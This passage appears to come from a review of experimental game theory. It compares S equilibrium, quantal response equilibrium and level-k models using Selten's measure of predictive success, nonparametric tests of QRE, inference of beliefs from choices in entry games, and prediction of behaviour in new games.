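A theory that allows many outcomes will be right more often, so a fair comparison has to penalize theories for the outcomes they allow. In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed taking a theory's hit rate, which is the share of observations it gets right, and subtracting the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows everything is always right and scores 1 − 1 = 0. A theory that allows a tenth of the outcomes and gets 60% of the observations right scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

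Goeree and García-Pola applied this measure to their thirteen games. For level-k they allowed any mixture of levels.

| Theory | Hit rate | Share of outcomes allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Regular QRE | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Level-k | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

S equilibrium was right about as often as regular QRE while allowing a quarter as many outcomes. With a separate ε for each game, it beat regular QRE in twelve of the thirteen games and level-k in ten.

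So a theory that leaves beliefs free can do well even after it is penalised for the outcomes it allows. But the comparison favours S equilibrium, because Goeree and García-Pola chose ε using the same score and the same data, while the sets for regular QRE and level-k have no parameter that could shrink them. The pooled estimate of ε was 0.167, which means that the most popular of three options must get at least 75% of the choices. Regular QRE has to allow for people who choose almost at random, and the score penalises it for all those outcomes. Much of S equilibrium's lead therefore comes from correctly assuming that most people choose fairly consistently, which is a claim about mistakes and not about beliefs.

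The hit rates also appear to count individual participants, since the 0.89 for G1 matches eight of its nine participants. Some hits are therefore easy to get. In g3, everyone playing R, everyone playing B and everyone playing Y are all equilibria, so a participant who picked the same option in every round counts as a hit, whichever option it was and however badly it did against the others' choices.

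They also used a standard statistical test to compare the theories, fitting one parameter to each game. The equal-trembles model in the next table is the version of Selten's theory that narrowly failed in g2. In the ranked-trembles model, players are less likely to choose worse options. Players in both models have correct beliefs.

| Model | Games in which the test rejects it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| S equilibrium | 0 |
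| Ranked trembles | 4 |
| Equal trembles | 5 |
| Level-k with Poisson levels | 7 |
| Logit QRE | 9 |

S equilibrium's zero error is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicts a whole region of frequencies for a given parameter, and any data inside that region count as a perfect fit. The other models usually predict only one set of frequencies or a few. In g3 the estimated ε was 1, its largest possible value, which allows half of all symmetric outcomes. The trembles models are a fairer comparison with logit QRE, and both fit better while keeping beliefs correct.

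Goeree and García-Pola then estimated each model on some of the games and predicted the rest, for every possible selection of games. S equilibrium predicted better than logit QRE in 99.9% of the comparisons, and equal trembles did so in 97.1%. Logit QRE beat level-k in 68.4%. The 16,368 comparisons all reuse the same thirteen games, so they are far from 16,368 independent tests. The researchers had also picked several of those games to expose weaknesses of QRE and level-k, so the gap might be smaller in randomly chosen games.

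They are right, however, that researchers who use QRE or level-k often choose the response rule or the mixture of levels after seeing the data. The resulting prediction is precise, but it is one of a large set of possible predictions that the researchers don't report. Only a plan published beforehand would show how large that set was.

### Testing across several games

Haile and colleagues' proof covers one game at a time. They suggest holding the noise fixed while the payoffs change, an assumption they call invariance. If a change in the game then raises the expected payoff of one option and leaves the others unchanged, people must choose that option more often, whatever form the noise takes.

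Melo and colleagues built their test on this assumption. For any two games, the test multiplies the change in each option's expected payoff by the change in how often people choose it, then adds the products. If beliefs are correct and noise is fixed, the sum can't be negative. Similar conditions apply to sequences of more than two games. Their 96 students played up to four card-matching games with three options each, which differed only in Row's payoffs. The next table compares Row's choices in two of the games. I calculated the payoffs from Column's average choices and, for comparison, from an even split.

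| Row's option | Third game: payoff against actual choices | Against an even split | Chosen | Fourth game: payoff against actual choices | Against an even split | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 34% | 17.8 | 20.0 | 47% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 46% | 19.7 | 16.7 | 22% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 20% | 17.3 | 16.7 | 31% |

Against Column's actual choices, the payoff from option 1 fell by 2.5 points between the games and the payoff from option 2 fell by only 0.3, yet people moved from option 2 to option 1. The sum is −0.39, which correct beliefs with fixed noise don't allow. If Row players expected Column to choose at random, as level-1 players do, the payoff they expected fell by 1.7 points for option 1 and 5 points for option 2. The sum is then +1.0, and the violation disappears. The test doesn't show that Row players held this wrong belief, but the belief would explain why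 they moved to option 1.

Every significant violation in the pooled data came from the Row role. Tested individually, only 29 of the 96 students violated QRE at the 5% level. This is weak support for QRE, because each student played a game only ten or twenty times, so the test could miss a real violation. Melo and colleagues also assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, though allowing for risk aversion hardly changed their results.

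In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) dropped that assumption as well. They let each person have any utility for money and any distribution of noise, as long as neither changed from round to round. A hundred students in Vienna each played 200 rounds of matching pennies, while one prize for each player varied between 10 and 48. The researchers then tested whether each person responded, with noise, to the actual choices of people in the other role.

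| Assumptions about each person | Share of people the test rejects |
|---|---|
| Values money in proportion, logit noise | 70% |
| One of these relaxed | about 50% |
| Any utility and any noise | 30% |

More than half of the apparent failures of QRE therefore came from the assumptions that researchers usually add to it. The remaining 30% is hard to dismiss, because in simulations with 200 choices the most flexible version of the test wrongly rejected between 8% and 13% of players who replied to their opponents' true frequencies. It rejected at least 94% of simulated players who replied to a wrong forecast, but those forecasts were badly wrong, and the test might miss smaller errors.

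With all players' data pooled, the test rejected even the most flexible form of QRE. Yet that form achieved over 90% of the largest possible improvement on random guessing. A large enough sample will refute any theory that isn't exactly right, so we can't judge from rejection alone whether a theory is useful.

The study also found a kind of noise that regular QRE rules out. People acted as if the option at the top of the screen paid about €3 (6% of the largest prize) more than it did.

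### Working out beliefs from choices

Hoelzemann and colleagues don't say why people fail the test, since altruism or odd attitudes to risk could be responsible. In 2022 Xie, one of the three, had attributed every departure from QRE to wrong beliefs, which let him infer what those beliefs were.

Suppose a firm gains 10 from entering a market if its rival stays out and loses 10 if the rival enters too. If the firm believes that the rival enters with probability ω, it expects entry to be worth 10 − 20ω. If it chooses by the logit rule with λ = 0.2 and enters 73% of the time, it must expect entry to be worth 5, so ω is 25%. If the rival enters half the time, the firm has underestimated the probability of entry.

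Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the profits. If the firm would really gain 15 by entering when its rival stays out and lose 5 when its rival enters, then a firm that correctly expected its rival to enter half the time would expect to earn 5 from entry. The same 73% entry rate would then be consistent with a correct belief.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need something that changes the rival's behaviour without affecting the firm's own profit. Suppose the rival enters 20% of markets of one kind, 50% of a second and 80% of a third, and the firm's profits for any given choice by the rival are the same in all three. If the firm's beliefs are correct, the value of entry must fall by the same amount from the first kind to the second as from the second to the third, whatever the profits are. Under the logit rule, the firm's entry rates could then be 73%, 50% and 27%, but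 not 73%, 70% and 27%. Recovering the beliefs takes another assumption, such as that the firm is right about two of the three kinds of market.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, applied this approach to retail chains deciding where to open stores. They assumed that a competitor's stores from the year before affect a chain's profits only through what the competitor does next, and that chains correctly predict what a competitor will do near its existing stores. They left beliefs about more distant markets free. They found evidence of biased beliefs. They also found that assuming correct beliefs understates how much competition reduces profits. The conclusion about distant markets depends on the assumption that chains predict correctly in nearby ones.

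### Predicting new games

Researchers can also test theories with free parameters by how well they predict choices in games not used to fit them. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) compares five models this way, using ten sets of data from earlier experiments. A model in which players reason a limited number of steps and also respond with noise predicted choices better than QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and noisy introspection.

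But the winning model's estimated parameters didn't make sense as descriptions of how people think, so Wright and Leyton-Brown searched among its variants and found a simpler family that predicted even better. A model can evidently predict choices well while being wrong about the beliefs behind them, so testing models only on choices can't replace asking people what they expect.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's behaviour better than the leading theories did, so the theories were missing patterns that are regular enough to learn. The researchers then built a version they could interpret, in which the precision of people's replies and their ability to reason about others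 both depended on how complex the game was. Most of the theories in the earlier contest hold these fixed from one game to the next. S equilibrium lets ε vary, but researchers can't predict how large it will be in a new game.
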